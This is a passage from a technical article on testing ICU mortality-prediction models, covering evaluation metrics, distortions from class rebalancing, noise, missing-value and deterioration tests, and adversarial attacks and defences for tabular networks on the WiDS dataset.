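| Flagging everyone | −1 | −1 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 |

Under attack, one model still flags 53 of the patients who die, and another still flags 5. The first does worse on this measure because its extra false alarms outweigh the extra deaths it catches. The order would reverse if staff accepted more than about 14 false alarms for each death caught. But staff who accepted that many would do better still by checking every patient, and wouldn't need a model.

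The Brier score evaluates predicted risks without a threshold. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 contributes 0.49 if she dies and 0.09 if she survives. Lower scores are better, but when few patients die, even a model that gives every patient the same risk can score low. If 9% of patients die, predicting a risk of 0.09 for everyone yields a Brier score of 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.082. A published Brier score of 0.07 therefore means little without this baseline for comparison.

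### AUC or precision-recall area

The backdoor experiment used the precision-recall area, which is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an area equal to the death rate, so an area of 0.30 would be modest in a unit where 20% of patients die and much better in a unit where 5% die.

Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over AUC whenever one outcome is rare. Their concern is reasonable, since the standard TabNet has a seemingly good AUC of 0.870 even though about three out of four of its alarms are false. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity is the wrong reason for the choice. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found that authors often repeat the recommendation without a citation or credit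 it to papers that don't make it.

Their argument rests on writing both measures in the same form. Take each patient who died, set the threshold *t* at her predicted risk, and find FPR(*t*), the share of survivors above it, and F(*t*), the share of all patients above it. With 9% mortality,

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

precision-recall area = 1 − 0.91 × average of FPR(*t*)/F(*t*)

The second formula divides by the share of patients flagged, so false alarms count for more at high thresholds, where the model flags few patients.

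Suppose a model ranks 1,000 patients, 90 of whom died, from highest to lowest risk, and places one who died directly below a survivor. Swapping the two corrects one of the 81,900 pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, so AUC rises by 1/81,900 wherever in the ranking they are. The precision-recall area is roughly the average of the precision at each death's position, so it depends on where the swap happens. Moving the third death from fifth to fourth place raises the precision there from 0.60 to 0.75, while moving the 80th death from 400th to 399th place raises it only from 0.2000 to 0.2005. The first swap therefore raises the area about 300 times as much as the second.

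The choice of measure should therefore depend on which mistakes matter for the intended use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for comparing models whose use is undecided. When missed cases do much more harm than false alarms, as in a warning system, they recommend a measure that gives more weight to mistakes among patients with low scores. The precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes among patients with high scores, so it suits uses where false alarms do a lot of harm and fairness between groups is not a concern. It is a poor fit for rationing beds, where fairness matters, because they also prove that choosing models by this area can favour groups with higher death rates.

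The argument about rarity is convincing, but it doesn't make AUC sufficient, since the collapsed TabNet has an AUC of 0.835. Neither area depends on the threshold a hospital uses, so neither shows how many alarms staff will receive.

### How rebalancing distorts predicted risks

In a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the flagged patients would die. For the five networks with standard training on WiDS, between 26% and 30% of them did. Either their thresholds are well below 0.5 or their predicted risks are too high. The published figures don't show which, but a common training method would inflate the predicted risks.

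Rebalancing gives deaths more influence during training. Oversampling repeats the records of patients who died or adds artificial ones. Undersampling discards the records of some survivors. Class weights leave the data unchanged but multiply the loss for each patient who died, so errors on those patients count more.

*Predicting ICU mortality*, from 2025, uses undersampling. Of 148,532 patients, 8,615 had died. The researchers kept everyone who died and an equal number of randomly chosen survivors, and discarded the other 131,302 records. They wanted to prevent a bias towards survival and ensure that the model "accurately estimates the probability of ICU patient mortality".

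Undersampling works against that second aim unless it is corrected for later. A model trained on a balanced table learns the risks in a population where half the patients die. WiDS has 10.6 survivors for every death, so balancing the table multiplies each patient's odds of death (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by 10.6. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.65, which is a risk of 73%.

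| True risk | Risk predicted after balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 8.6% (the average in WiDS) | 50% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% |

These figures assume a model that learns the balanced table perfectly. Real models will differ somewhat, but the direction is the same.

Among 100 patients with a true risk of 5%, about five should die, but the balanced model predicts 36 deaths. If the model were used to compare hospitals, an ordinary hospital would seem to have saved 31 lives. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 73% for a patient whose true risk is 20% might also wrongly conclude that further treatment is hopeless.

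Class weights have the same effect. Brima and Atemkeng give three formulas. The most common divides the total number of patients by the number of classes times the number of patients in the class. For WiDS, this gives a weight of 5.79 for each death and 0.55 for each survivor, again a ratio of 10.6. Another formula divides the median class frequency by the frequency of the class. With two classes the median is always one half, so the weights are identical to those from the first formula.

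The remaining formula assumes that each additional record of the same kind adds less information. A setting, *β*, determines how far the formula shifts the risks. With *β* = 0.9999, a death in WiDS would count 1.8 times as much as a survivor, and the patient with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of 31%.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) argued against these methods in general, using logistic regression. Defenders of the methods can reply in several ways.

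At a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on the original table often flags few of the patients who die, because few patients have a risk that high. Lowering the threshold solves this problem without changing the predicted risks. A model trained perfectly on a balanced table flags the same patients at a threshold of 0.5 as a model trained perfectly on the original table does at 0.086.

Another argument for the weights is that they treat a missed death as worse than a false alarm. This is true, but they fix how much worse during training. A threshold can be changed afterwards, so an emergency team and a ward with few nurses can make different trade-offs with the same model.

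I think the strongest reply is that rebalancing might help a neural network learn what distinguishes dying patients. The network updates its weights after each small batch of records, and a batch of 32 patients from WiDS contains fewer than three deaths on average. Logistic regression can't show whether more deaths per batch would help the network learn. If they do, AUC on untouched patients should rise. If only recall rises, the method has probably just moved the threshold.

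*Predicting ICU mortality* also mentions real savings in time and memory, which may be reason enough when the table is large and the computer is small.

*Identifying pertinent cohorts and addressing imbalance for robust intensive care survival analysis* (2026) proposes a new way to generate artificial ICU patients for rebalancing. The usual method, SMOTE, creates records between existing ones and has trouble with discrete features, such as admission type. The new method uses a generative network designed to handle them. The paper's abstract reports better classification but doesn't mention calibration, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks still match death rates.

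The distortion is easy to correct if the ratio is known. In the ideal case, dividing the predicted odds by 10.6, or equivalently subtracting 2.36 from *z*, removes it. In practice, a hospital should then check calibration on patient records that have not been rebalanced.

The test patients must keep their natural death rate as well. Suppose a model catches 80% of deaths and wrongly flags 20% of survivors. Its precision is 80% on a balanced test set, but about 20% among patients with 5.8% mortality, the rate in the full table of *Predicting ICU mortality*.

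### An F1 of 0.93 at 4.8% mortality

Gallardo Gómez and colleagues, whose study of death within 72 hours appeared in the first section, report an F1 score of 0.93 for a random forest. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The standard TabNet on WiDS has an F1 of 0.39 for deaths. The two studies use different patients and outcomes, but an F1 of 0.93 would still be remarkable. If precision and recall were both 0.93, the model would correctly predict about 45 of 48 deaths among 1,000 patients, with only three or four false alarms.

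F1 also depends on which class it is calculated for, and the abstract doesn't specify the class. The table shows what a model that predicts survival for every patient would score at 4.8% mortality.

| Version of F1 | Score when the model flags nobody |
|---|---|
| For deaths | 0 |
| For survivors | 0.975 |
| Simple average of the two | 0.49 |
| Average weighted by class size | 0.93 |

A useless model can therefore match the headline figure if that figure is a weighted average, and would exceed it if the figure describes survivors. It is easy to report the figure for survivors by accident. The study cites caret, an R package that by default treats the first of two classes as the one to detect, and software often lists survivors first.

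A balanced test set could also explain the score. A model that flags 93% of the patients who died and 7% of survivors has an F1 for deaths of 0.93 if half the test patients died, but only 0.56 if 4.8% did.

The random forest may still be useful. Gallardo Gómez and colleagues say they chose it partly for its ability to predict deaths, and they also report balanced accuracy and recall, which are better measures of that ability. But the F1 alone doesn't establish that the model finds dying patients, and its narrow confidence interval, 0.93 to 0.94, shows only that the F1 would be similar with another sample of patients.

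Brima and Atemkeng use the weighted F1 as their main measure of performance, which gives survivors 95% of the weight when mortality is 5%. Their finding that XGBoost stays steadier than neural networks as outcomes become rarer may well be right, but the weighted F1 is a poor measure of how many deaths each model correctly predicts.

### How to report an adversarial test

A hospital or researcher could avoid most of these problems by reporting a test as follows.

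1. **Set the threshold before the attack.** Choose it on patients who are not in the test set, and choose it so that all the models flag the same share of patients, such as 277 per 1,000. Matching recall is an alternative if the hospital has a minimum in mind. Then run the attack against that threshold. For the collapsed TabNet this would mean a much higher threshold, and its robust accuracy would probably end up well below 58.4%, since a higher threshold makes every attack easier.

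2. **Attack both classes and report them separately.** For the standard TabNet, that means searching for changes that hide the 72 correctly flagged deaths and for changes that turn the 705 correctly unflagged survivors into false alarms. Averaging the two results would bring back the old problem. A model that flags everyone keeps 100% of deaths and 0% of survivors, for an average of 50%. The standard TabNet keeps 5.3% of deaths and at most 77.5% of survivors, so its average can't exceed 41%.

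3. **Include two useless models in every table.** One flags everyone and the other flags nobody. They cost nothing to compute, and a reader can see at once whether a good score requires any knowledge of the patients.

4. **Give counts of false alarms.** "205 false alarms per 1,000 patients" is easier for a ward to judge than a precision of 25.9%. MCC is a useful check for collapse, and net benefit is better for a decision, provided that clinicians have chosen the exchange rate.

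5. **Check calibration, then measure how far the attack moves the risks.** Compare predicted and observed deaths among patients at low, medium and high risk, at the natural death rate. After the attack, report the change in predicted risk for all attacked patients, including those whose class stayed the same. An attack that moves a patient from 0.95 to 0.55 flips nothing at a threshold of 0.5, but it could change her place in a queue.

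6. **Give intervals that reflect the number of deaths.** With 90 deaths, a recall of 79.6% has a 95% interval of about 71% to 88%. Narrowing the interval for a robust accuracy of 64% to two points either way takes about 2,200 deaths, or nearly 25,000 patients at 9% mortality. The benchmark's own standard deviations on WiDS are all below one percentage point, but they leave out the effect of retraining. A fuller interval would include it and would also resample whole hospitals, because patients in the same hospital share equipment, staff and habits of measurement.

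## Testing measurement error, missing values and deteriorating patients

A hospital can test how its model handles measurement errors, missing values and deteriorating patients without searching for the most damaging change to the inputs, but it first has to decide whether the prediction should stay the same in each case.

### When a changed record deserves a changed prediction

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this formally with an imaginary oracle, O, that knows the true class of every input. If *x* is the original input, *x*′ the altered one and *f* the model, the model can fail in two ways:

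| Fault | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) | O(*x*′) = O(*x*) |
| Too invariant | *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | O(*x*′) ≠ O(*x*) |

An adversarial search detects only excessive sensitivity to changes in the input. Using handwritten digits, Tramèr's group demonstrated the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer when it should change it. One network was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered images within that limit to make them look like other digits. The network's answers matched those of human readers on 60% of the images altered by a program, but only 12% of those altered by hand. The more robust networks they tested gave answers that differed from people's more often.

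In intensive care, the correct risk for an altered row can depend on why the values changed. Suppose the lactate of the invented woman with pneumonia changes from 4.1 to 2.1. If someone falsified the result, her risk is the same as before. If her lactate really is 2.1, she is probably healthier and the predicted risk should fall. The model receives identical numbers in both cases, so it can't be right in both. A tester can reasonably ask only that small changes move the predicted risk a little and that dangerous changes clearly raise it.

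The perturbation budget can't determine which changes in a patient's data should change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always puts inputs with the same true answer closer together than inputs with different answers as it is to build a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new case by copying the answer of its nearest neighbour. For ICU patients, that would mean predicting death perfectly. Clinicians therefore have to specify how the prediction should respond to changes in each field.

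| Change to the record | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A repeat measurement in a stable patient | The risk barely moves |
| A result gets lost on its way to the model | The risk moves towards that of similar patients, and the model gives a warning |
| Someone enters a value in the wrong unit | Software stops the record before the model makes a prediction |
| A vital sign drifts into a dangerous range | The risk rises |

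### Noise of a realistic size

A noise test checks whether a second set of measurements, taken from the same patient in the same condition, would have changed the prediction. For each measurement, it requires the laboratory's or device's own error and the amount by which the true value fluctuates in a stable patient. Laboratories can get the first by measuring control samples repeatedly. The second is harder to find for intensive care, because values may fluctuate less in healthy volunteers than in ICU patients.

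If the two sources are independent, their standard deviations combine as

σ = √(σ_lab² + σ_patient²)

With invented values of 0.12 and 0.16 mmol/L for lactate, σ is 0.20 mmol/L. The recorded value and a repeat measurement would each contain its own error of this size, so they would typically differ by √2 × 0.20, or 0.28 mmol/L.

The tester then makes perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each record and counts how many change class. Suppose σ is 3 beats per minute for the woman's heart rate and 4 mmHg for her systolic pressure. With the weights from the first section, the noise gives her *z* a standard deviation of 0.22. Her *z* is 0.12 above the threshold, so about 29% of her copies become predicted survivors. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.90, the copies would almost never change class.

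Testers should add noise to the original readings, before software picks out the daily extremes, because random error tends to raise the recorded maximum and lower the minimum. If a patient's heart rate stays at 100 all day and the error in each hourly reading has a standard deviation of 3, the highest of the 24 readings will average about 106 and the lowest about 94. WiDS contains no hourly readings, so a hospital would need its own data for this step.

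Independent noise also doesn't simulate errors that patients share. For example, a badly calibrated analyser might raise every lactate by 0.3 for a week. To test for such errors, the tester should shift one measurement by the same amount for everyone in a separate run.

### Random changes and worst-case changes of equal size

A fair comparison of noise with an adversarial search uses the same patients, constraints and distance for both. In the simple 186-feature model from the threat-model section, the worst change moves *z* about 13.6 times as far as a typical random one.

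Suppose the search can lower *z* by 1.36 within its budget, while random changes of the same length move it up or down by about 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the search flips the prediction for every patient with a predicted risk between 0.50 and 0.80. Random changes flip a patient's prediction more than 5% of the time only if her predicted risk is below 0.54. The most damaging of 1,000 random changes would lower *z* by about 0.32, less than a quarter of the search's reduction.

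Neural networks needn't follow these numbers, but they too need both tests.

### Lost values and tests that nobody ordered

A single missing value can change a prediction much more than noise does. If the woman's lactate of 4.1 is missing and software fills in a typical 2.0, her predicted risk drops from 0.53 to 0.33. The tester should therefore delete values from complete records, run the hospital's own gap-filling software, and compare the predictions before and after.

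Deleting values at random is easy but unrealistic. A blood gas machine reports several results from one sample, so those results tend to go missing together. A failed interface can remove one measurement from every patient's record, and a delay can remove the last few hours of results. Copying the gaps from another real patient's record is one good way to make them realistic. These tests also check for accidental versions of the missing-value trigger that Joe and colleagues planted.

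In their review, Balendran and colleagues found that about 20% of the applications using clinical data addressed missing values. Some studies removed values at random, some in patterns, and some removed a whole measurement. One study chose which inputs to keep based on their clinical usefulness, cost and ease of collection, which is closer to the decision a hospital faces.

Why a value is missing matters because doctors order tests when they are worried. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied 14,199 pneumonia patients. A 0 in the patients' records could mean that nobody had measured the value or that staff had assumed it was normal. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gave them a lower risk. This is sensible if doctors skipped the test because the patient looked well, but dangerous if the laboratory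 lost the result.

To check whether a model distinguishes lost results from tests that were never ordered, evaluators can delete a test result only for patients who had one. Their predicted risk should move towards the average for similar patients who also had the test. If it instead falls to the level of patients whose doctors never ordered the test, the model is treating a lost result as a sign of low risk.

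Supplying values that were missing in training can also cause problems. In the same data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0 and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had coded every rate in that range as normal. If a hospital connected its monitors to this model, most patients would have heart rates for which the model had no training examples. Caruana and colleagues say it isn't clear what the model should predict for them.

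### Wrong units and typing errors

Entry errors are often large and affect a single field, so small noise spread across the record doesn't imitate them. The tester has to insert them one at a time. Here are five that could affect the woman with pneumonia, whose original risk was 0.53:

| Error | Original | Recorded | Would a range check stop it? | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate digits swapped | 4.1 | 1.4 | No | 0.28 |
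| Lactate decimal point lost | 4.1 | 41 | Yes | above 0.99 |
| Lactate entered in mg/dL | 4.1 | 37 | Yes | above 0.99 |
| Heart rate digits swapped | 118 | 181 | No | 0.80 |
| One digit of systolic pressure mistyped | 88 | 98 | No | 0.46 |

The range check catches the two most extreme errors. It misses three believable ones, two of which change the model's prediction from death to survival. The hospital should report how many inserted errors its software catches and how much the rest change the predicted risk.

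An adversarial search can help decide which entries need a second check. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used one on a neural network that predicted death from MIMIC-III records. The search looks for changes that alter the predicted class while keeping their total size, multiplied by a setting, λ, small. After each step, it cancels any change smaller than λ, so it concentrates on a few entries. The researchers wanted few changes because altering many fields at once can make the record describe a new illness. For example, adding both high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of a patient with neither would invent a heart condition.

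They combined the results into a susceptibility score for each measurement, so that staff could take extra care where a wrong value would do the most harm. The score reflects how strongly the model relies on a measurement, but a hospital would also need to know how often staff record it incorrectly. A moderately influential value that nurses type by hand may deserve more attention than a highly influential one that comes straight from a machine.

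### Making a patient worse, one step at a time

The tests so far mostly look for predictions that move too much. A deterioration test looks for predictions that move too little:

1. Choose a real patient who survived and whose vital signs were healthy.
2. Worsen one measurement in small steps, adjusting any other fields that depend on it.
3. Record the predicted risk at each step. It should rise, and it should cross the alarm threshold by the point at which doctors would act.
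4. Repeat in the other direction, since very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous.
5. Worsen several measurements together, in combinations that occur in real illnesses.

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, carried out the largest test of this kind described here. They trained models on 48-hour records of 21,139 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, 13.2% of which ended in death, and 30,681 from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, where 11.5% did. They also tested models of five-year survival on 248,751 breast cancer and 205,555 lung cancer records.

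The researchers generated 177,507 artificial cases for the ICU models. They based the tests of abnormal vital signs on the records of five real survivors, changing six vital signs at once in 126,950 cases, two in 42,500 and one in 7,075. Another 970 cases varied the Glasgow Coma Scale score, and 12 showed gradual deterioration.

The main results cover three models trained on MIMIC-III: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; an LSTM, a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries information forward; and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. The table shows the share of dangerous cases each model recognised.

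| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The six percentages average 36.5%, so the models missed 63.5% of cases on average. The article's abstract puts the share of "injuries" missed at 66%, which may refer to the coma scale cases, since the article describes those as mild, moderate or severe injuries.

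The channel-wise LSTM gave a patient with a coma score of 10 a risk of 0.01, but gave a less impaired patient with a score of 12 a risk of 0.58. It gave rapid breathing an average risk of 0.05, far below its alarm threshold of 0.22. When all six vital signs were dangerously high, logistic regression in every case predicted a lower risk than it did for the healthy starting patient. One reason is that it gave negative weights to 13 of the 17 measurements, including a strongly negative one to temperature, so a fever lowered the predicted risk.

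Logistic regression did best on the coma scale, where lower scores are worse. It can't represent a measurement that is dangerous when it is too high or too low, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a value increases.

Transformers, a newer type of neural network, responded to abnormal vital signs better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. XGBoost hardly responded. The article describes the random forest's response as good in the results but low in the discussion. Rebalancing the training data, by adding artificial deaths or giving deaths more weight, did not consistently help.

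The cancer models had similar gaps. The breast cancer network produced no alert at any tumour size when only size was varied, but it identified at least 90% of cases in which tumour size, lymph nodes and grade were all severe.

### How much the responsiveness scores prove

The 177,507 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them are variations on five patients. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and Pias and colleagues labelled the rest using published ranges for healthy vital signs, counting a patient as a death if a value stayed in the critical range throughout. But a patient with one badly abnormal vital sign and otherwise healthy values may well survive, so some of the supposed misses could be reasonable predictions.

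The single-vital test may also produce impossible records, because it varies one measurement across its whole observed range and leaves the others unchanged. For example, it could lower a patient's systolic pressure to 60 while diastolic pressure stays at 75, although systolic pressure is always the higher of the two.

The researchers created the 12 deterioration cases by starting from healthy patients and using the LSTM's own gradient to move them towards its decision boundary. Adversarial attacks use the same mathematics for a different purpose. The cases that the LSTM detected had average risks of 0.22 or 0.23, right at the usual threshold, so a slightly higher threshold could have reduced its detections from 8 to 0.

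Like recall under attack, the recognition rates also do not measure false alarms. A better test would include mild changes that should not trigger an alarm.

The most convincing results depend on whether the predicted risk rises or falls. If it falls when six vital signs worsen, a tester can object without knowing whether the patient would have died. The logistic regression would still fail even if doctors disputed many of the labels in this study.

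Real patients can also deteriorate in ways that such a test does not simulate. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) describes a patient whom three types of model all failed to identify as high-risk. The highest predicted risk was 18%, because the recorded laboratory values didn't clearly show the decline. Altering those values would not have exposed this weakness, because the information the models needed was not in the record.

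### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their death rate.

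Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but had no good way to find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care.

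Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again with a model that adds up values from separate graphs, one for each measurement and a few for pairs of measurements. Doctors can inspect the asthma graph and delete or redraw it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

An ordinary test set can't reveal this fault because its asthmatic patients received the same intensive treatment, so the model predicts their outcomes correctly. Removing the pattern might even lower the model's AUC.

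Treatment also makes deterioration tests harder to interpret. If the predicted risk stays flat as breathing gets faster, the model may not have learned that fast breathing is dangerous, or doctors may have treated the fast-breathing patients in the training data so well that few died. Textbook normal ranges can't show which explanation is right.

Fields that record treatment need particular care. *Interpretable machine learning for in-hospital mortality prediction in ICU patients* (2026), a study of brain injury, warns that mannitol, a drug that reduces pressure in the skull, marks extremely severe cases. Deleting mannitol from a record might therefore lower the predicted risk, although a patient who needed the drug and didn't get it would be worse off. If a tester worsens the vital signs but leaves the treatment fields empty, the record describes a severely ill patient whom nobody has treated,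 and the training data may contain few such patients.

Decisions to stop treatment also affect the data. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of neurological intensive care patients, could not separate deaths after life support was withdrawn from other deaths. It cautions against reading its predictions as the risk of death without treatment.

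Before asking doctors to label test cases, a hospital should specify whether they are estimating a patient's risk with usual care or without it. The hospital can use past records to check only the risk with usual care, and a well-calibrated model will look wrong if doctors estimate the risk without it.

### Moving a model to another hospital

A new hospital can differ in its patients, measurements and treatments at once. The neurological study trained its model on MIMIC-IV, which comes from one Boston hospital, and tested it on eICU. It notes that hospitals may have different thresholds for ordering laboratory tests, putting patients on ventilators, giving drugs to raise blood pressure and admitting patients to intensive care.

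Such habits can change the meaning of a field even when its name and unit stay the same. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate only in patients who look very ill, so that 4% of patients without a result die. At another hospital, the night shift rarely measures it in anyone, and 9% of patients without a result die. A model trained on the first hospital's data would underestimate the risk for patients without a result at the second.

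Much of the recent work does not include this test. The brain injury study used data from a single centre and had no external validation. Its model identified 72.3% of deaths there, with a precision of 36.0%. *Application of machine learning prediction models for in-hospital mortality* (2026) reports that a tree-based model predicted death better than SOFA in patients with sepsis and diabetes. That study also used data from one centre, and it describes its models as hypothesis-generating until other hospitals have tested them.

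Moving a model between groups of patients at one hospital is an easier test. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, trained logistic regression on the men in MIMIC-III and tested it on the women. It reached an AUC of 0.799, slightly better than a model trained on women, perhaps because there were more men to learn from. The result is encouraging, but the men and women had the same laboratories, staff and record system, which are most likely to change between hospitals.

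A developer with data from many hospitals can leave out whole hospitals during training and test the model on them, with the threshold for flagging patients fixed in advance. The results should include calibration and the share of patients flagged at each hospital. Copying one hospital's pattern of missing values onto another's patients would show how much of any decline in performance comes from differences in how hospitals order tests.

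Models need repeated testing because using them can change the data they depend on. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions. When staff act on predictions, the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes shifts, and retraining on the new records can make the model worse.

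### What robustness studies usually test

Balendran and colleagues group the field into eight concepts. Applied to an ICU survival model, they look like this:

| Concept | Possible ICU test |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Add realistic error to blood pressure readings |
| Missing data | Remove all the results from one blood sample |
| Label noise | Check for wrongly recorded outcomes |
| Imbalanced data | Measure performance when few patients die |
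| Choice of features | Retrain without the APACHE probabilities |
| Model design and training | Retrain the network from a different random start |
| New populations and settings | Test at hospitals left out of training |
| Adversarial attacks | Search for a valid record that flips the prediction |

The reviewers counted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and concept. Altered inputs made up 27% of them and imbalanced data only 3%, although imbalance affects almost every ICU mortality dataset. Intensive care accounted for 6.1% of the combinations, which means that much of what researchers know about robustness in medicine comes from other kinds of patients and data.

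None of the eight concepts covers whether the predicted risk rises when a patient gets worse. This may be partly because the reviewers searched mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and stopped in March 2023, two years before the responsiveness study appeared. But the gap also follows from the usual meaning of robustness, which is stability under change. A model that gave every patient the same risk would pass any test that measures only stability.

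## Making the model harder to mislead

A useful defense has to block misleading changes to the input while still letting the model respond to real ones. A hospital should also check whether the defense works against an attacker who knows about it, and how it affects predictions for rare, extremely ill patients, whose true records can look as strange as falsified ones.

### Training on altered records

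Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. It looks for the model weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in Δ of ℓ(*h*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

*x* is a patient's record, *y* the true outcome, *δ* a change to the record and Δ the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that makes the prediction worst. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to predict as well as possible on records changed in that way. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates it with a short attack such as PGD. The attack is repeated throughout training because the worst change can differ as the weights are updated.

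The table shows the effect on WiDS for four networks and omits TabNet, which collapsed. Robust accuracy is the percentage measured after CAA with ε = 0.5. False alarms are per 1,000 patients with unaltered records, calculated from the precision and recall that Simonetto and colleagues published.

| Network | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | False alarms, standard | False alarms, adversarial |
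|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 45.9 | 65.1 | 169 | 186 |
| RLN | 60.9 | 66.6 | 185 | 191 |
| VIME | 50.3 | 52.1 | 153 | 158 |
| STG | 63.8 | 45.2 | 199 | 92 |

TabTransformer gains the most from retraining. Under attack, it flags 59 of 90 deaths instead of 41, but it also raises 17 more false alarms. Its AUC drops only from 0.874 to 0.869. STG seems to get worse mostly because the retrained network flags far fewer patients.

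*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, calls the poor balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy a key limitation of adversarial training. On WiDS, the loss of ordinary accuracy looks small for three of the four networks.

A defence can also appear to work because it makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the model's weak spots. A search that doesn't need gradients would then find many more failures. Djilani and colleagues tested the retrained TabTransformer with two attacks. Its recall was 66.3% under CAPGD, which uses gradients, and 65.2% under CAA, which adds the gradient-free search MOEVA. The small difference suggests that the improvement is real, at least within this budget.

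Adversarial training doesn't reject any patient's record, but it could make a model less sensitive to deterioration. Djilani and colleagues report a training budget of 0.3, which allows a change of 6 mmol/L in lactate alone, using the same rescaling and lactate range as before. The program may therefore raise a survivor's lactate from 1.5 to 7.5 and train the network to keep predicting survival. A real patient whose lactate rose that much would be in serious danger. A hospital should repeat the deterioration test after adversarial training. A separate, smaller limit for each field would probably be safer than one large budget.

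### Adding artificial patients

Synthetic data augmentation gives the network more records to learn from. Simonetto and colleagues used five generators of artificial records, as well as Cutmix, which mixes the rows of two real patients. They made 100 artificial records for each real one and paired every batch of real patients with an artificial batch of the same size. When they combined this with adversarial training, they attacked half the real records and half the artificial ones. They tested the networks only on real patients.

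Artificial records alone usually made the networks easier to mislead. With standard training, five of the six methods lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy on WiDS, and five of the six lowered RLN's. The exception both times was TVAE, a generator that compresses records and learns to rebuild them. The results with adversarial training are better:

| Source of extra records | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
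|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 66.6 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| CTGAN | 68.1 | collapsed | collapsed | 73.8 |
| TVAE | 66.7 | 71.1 | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| GOGGLE | 67.5 | 69.1 | 59.2 | 66.0 |
| WGAN | 65.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 46.4 |
| TableGAN | 62.2 | 66.1 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Cutmix | 50.8 | 59.9 | 43.5 | 41.2 |

CTGAN gives the best result for two networks but makes the other two perform very badly. Cutmix is the best method more often than any other across the benchmark, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and task, but on WiDS it ranks last or second to last for every network.

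No generator did best everywhere, likely for several reasons. Each generator is built to reproduce particular patterns, and the patterns that matter differ from table to table. GOGGLE, for example, learns a graph of which features depend on which, while CTGAN emphasizes rare categories. The extra records also change how many patients a network flags. The Cutmix networks flag relatively few, so their poor results are partly a threshold effect. Cutmix can also create impossible patients, for instance by combining one person's lowest blood pressure with another's highest.

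STG with CTGAN and adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy of any WiDS model that didn't collapse, 73.8%. Its precision is 0.193, so about four in five of its alarms are false. It still flags 66 deaths under attack, compared with 57 for the original STG, but it raises 320 false alarms per 1,000 patients, compared with 199. RLN with TVAE and adversarial training still flags 64 deaths, with 224 false alarms. Most wards would surely prefer RLN despite its lower robust accuracy.

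### Changing the examples of a foundation model

A tabular foundation model uses past patients' records as examples, so either its weights or its examples can be changed to make it harder to mislead. Djilani and colleagues tried both. To change the examples, they divided the records into five parts and attacked one part while the model used the other four. They put the altered records back with their true outcomes and moved on to the next part. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original records so that no example moved further than the budget of 0.3.

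These are the models' recall figures on WiDS after CAA, with CAA also providing the attacks during the repair:

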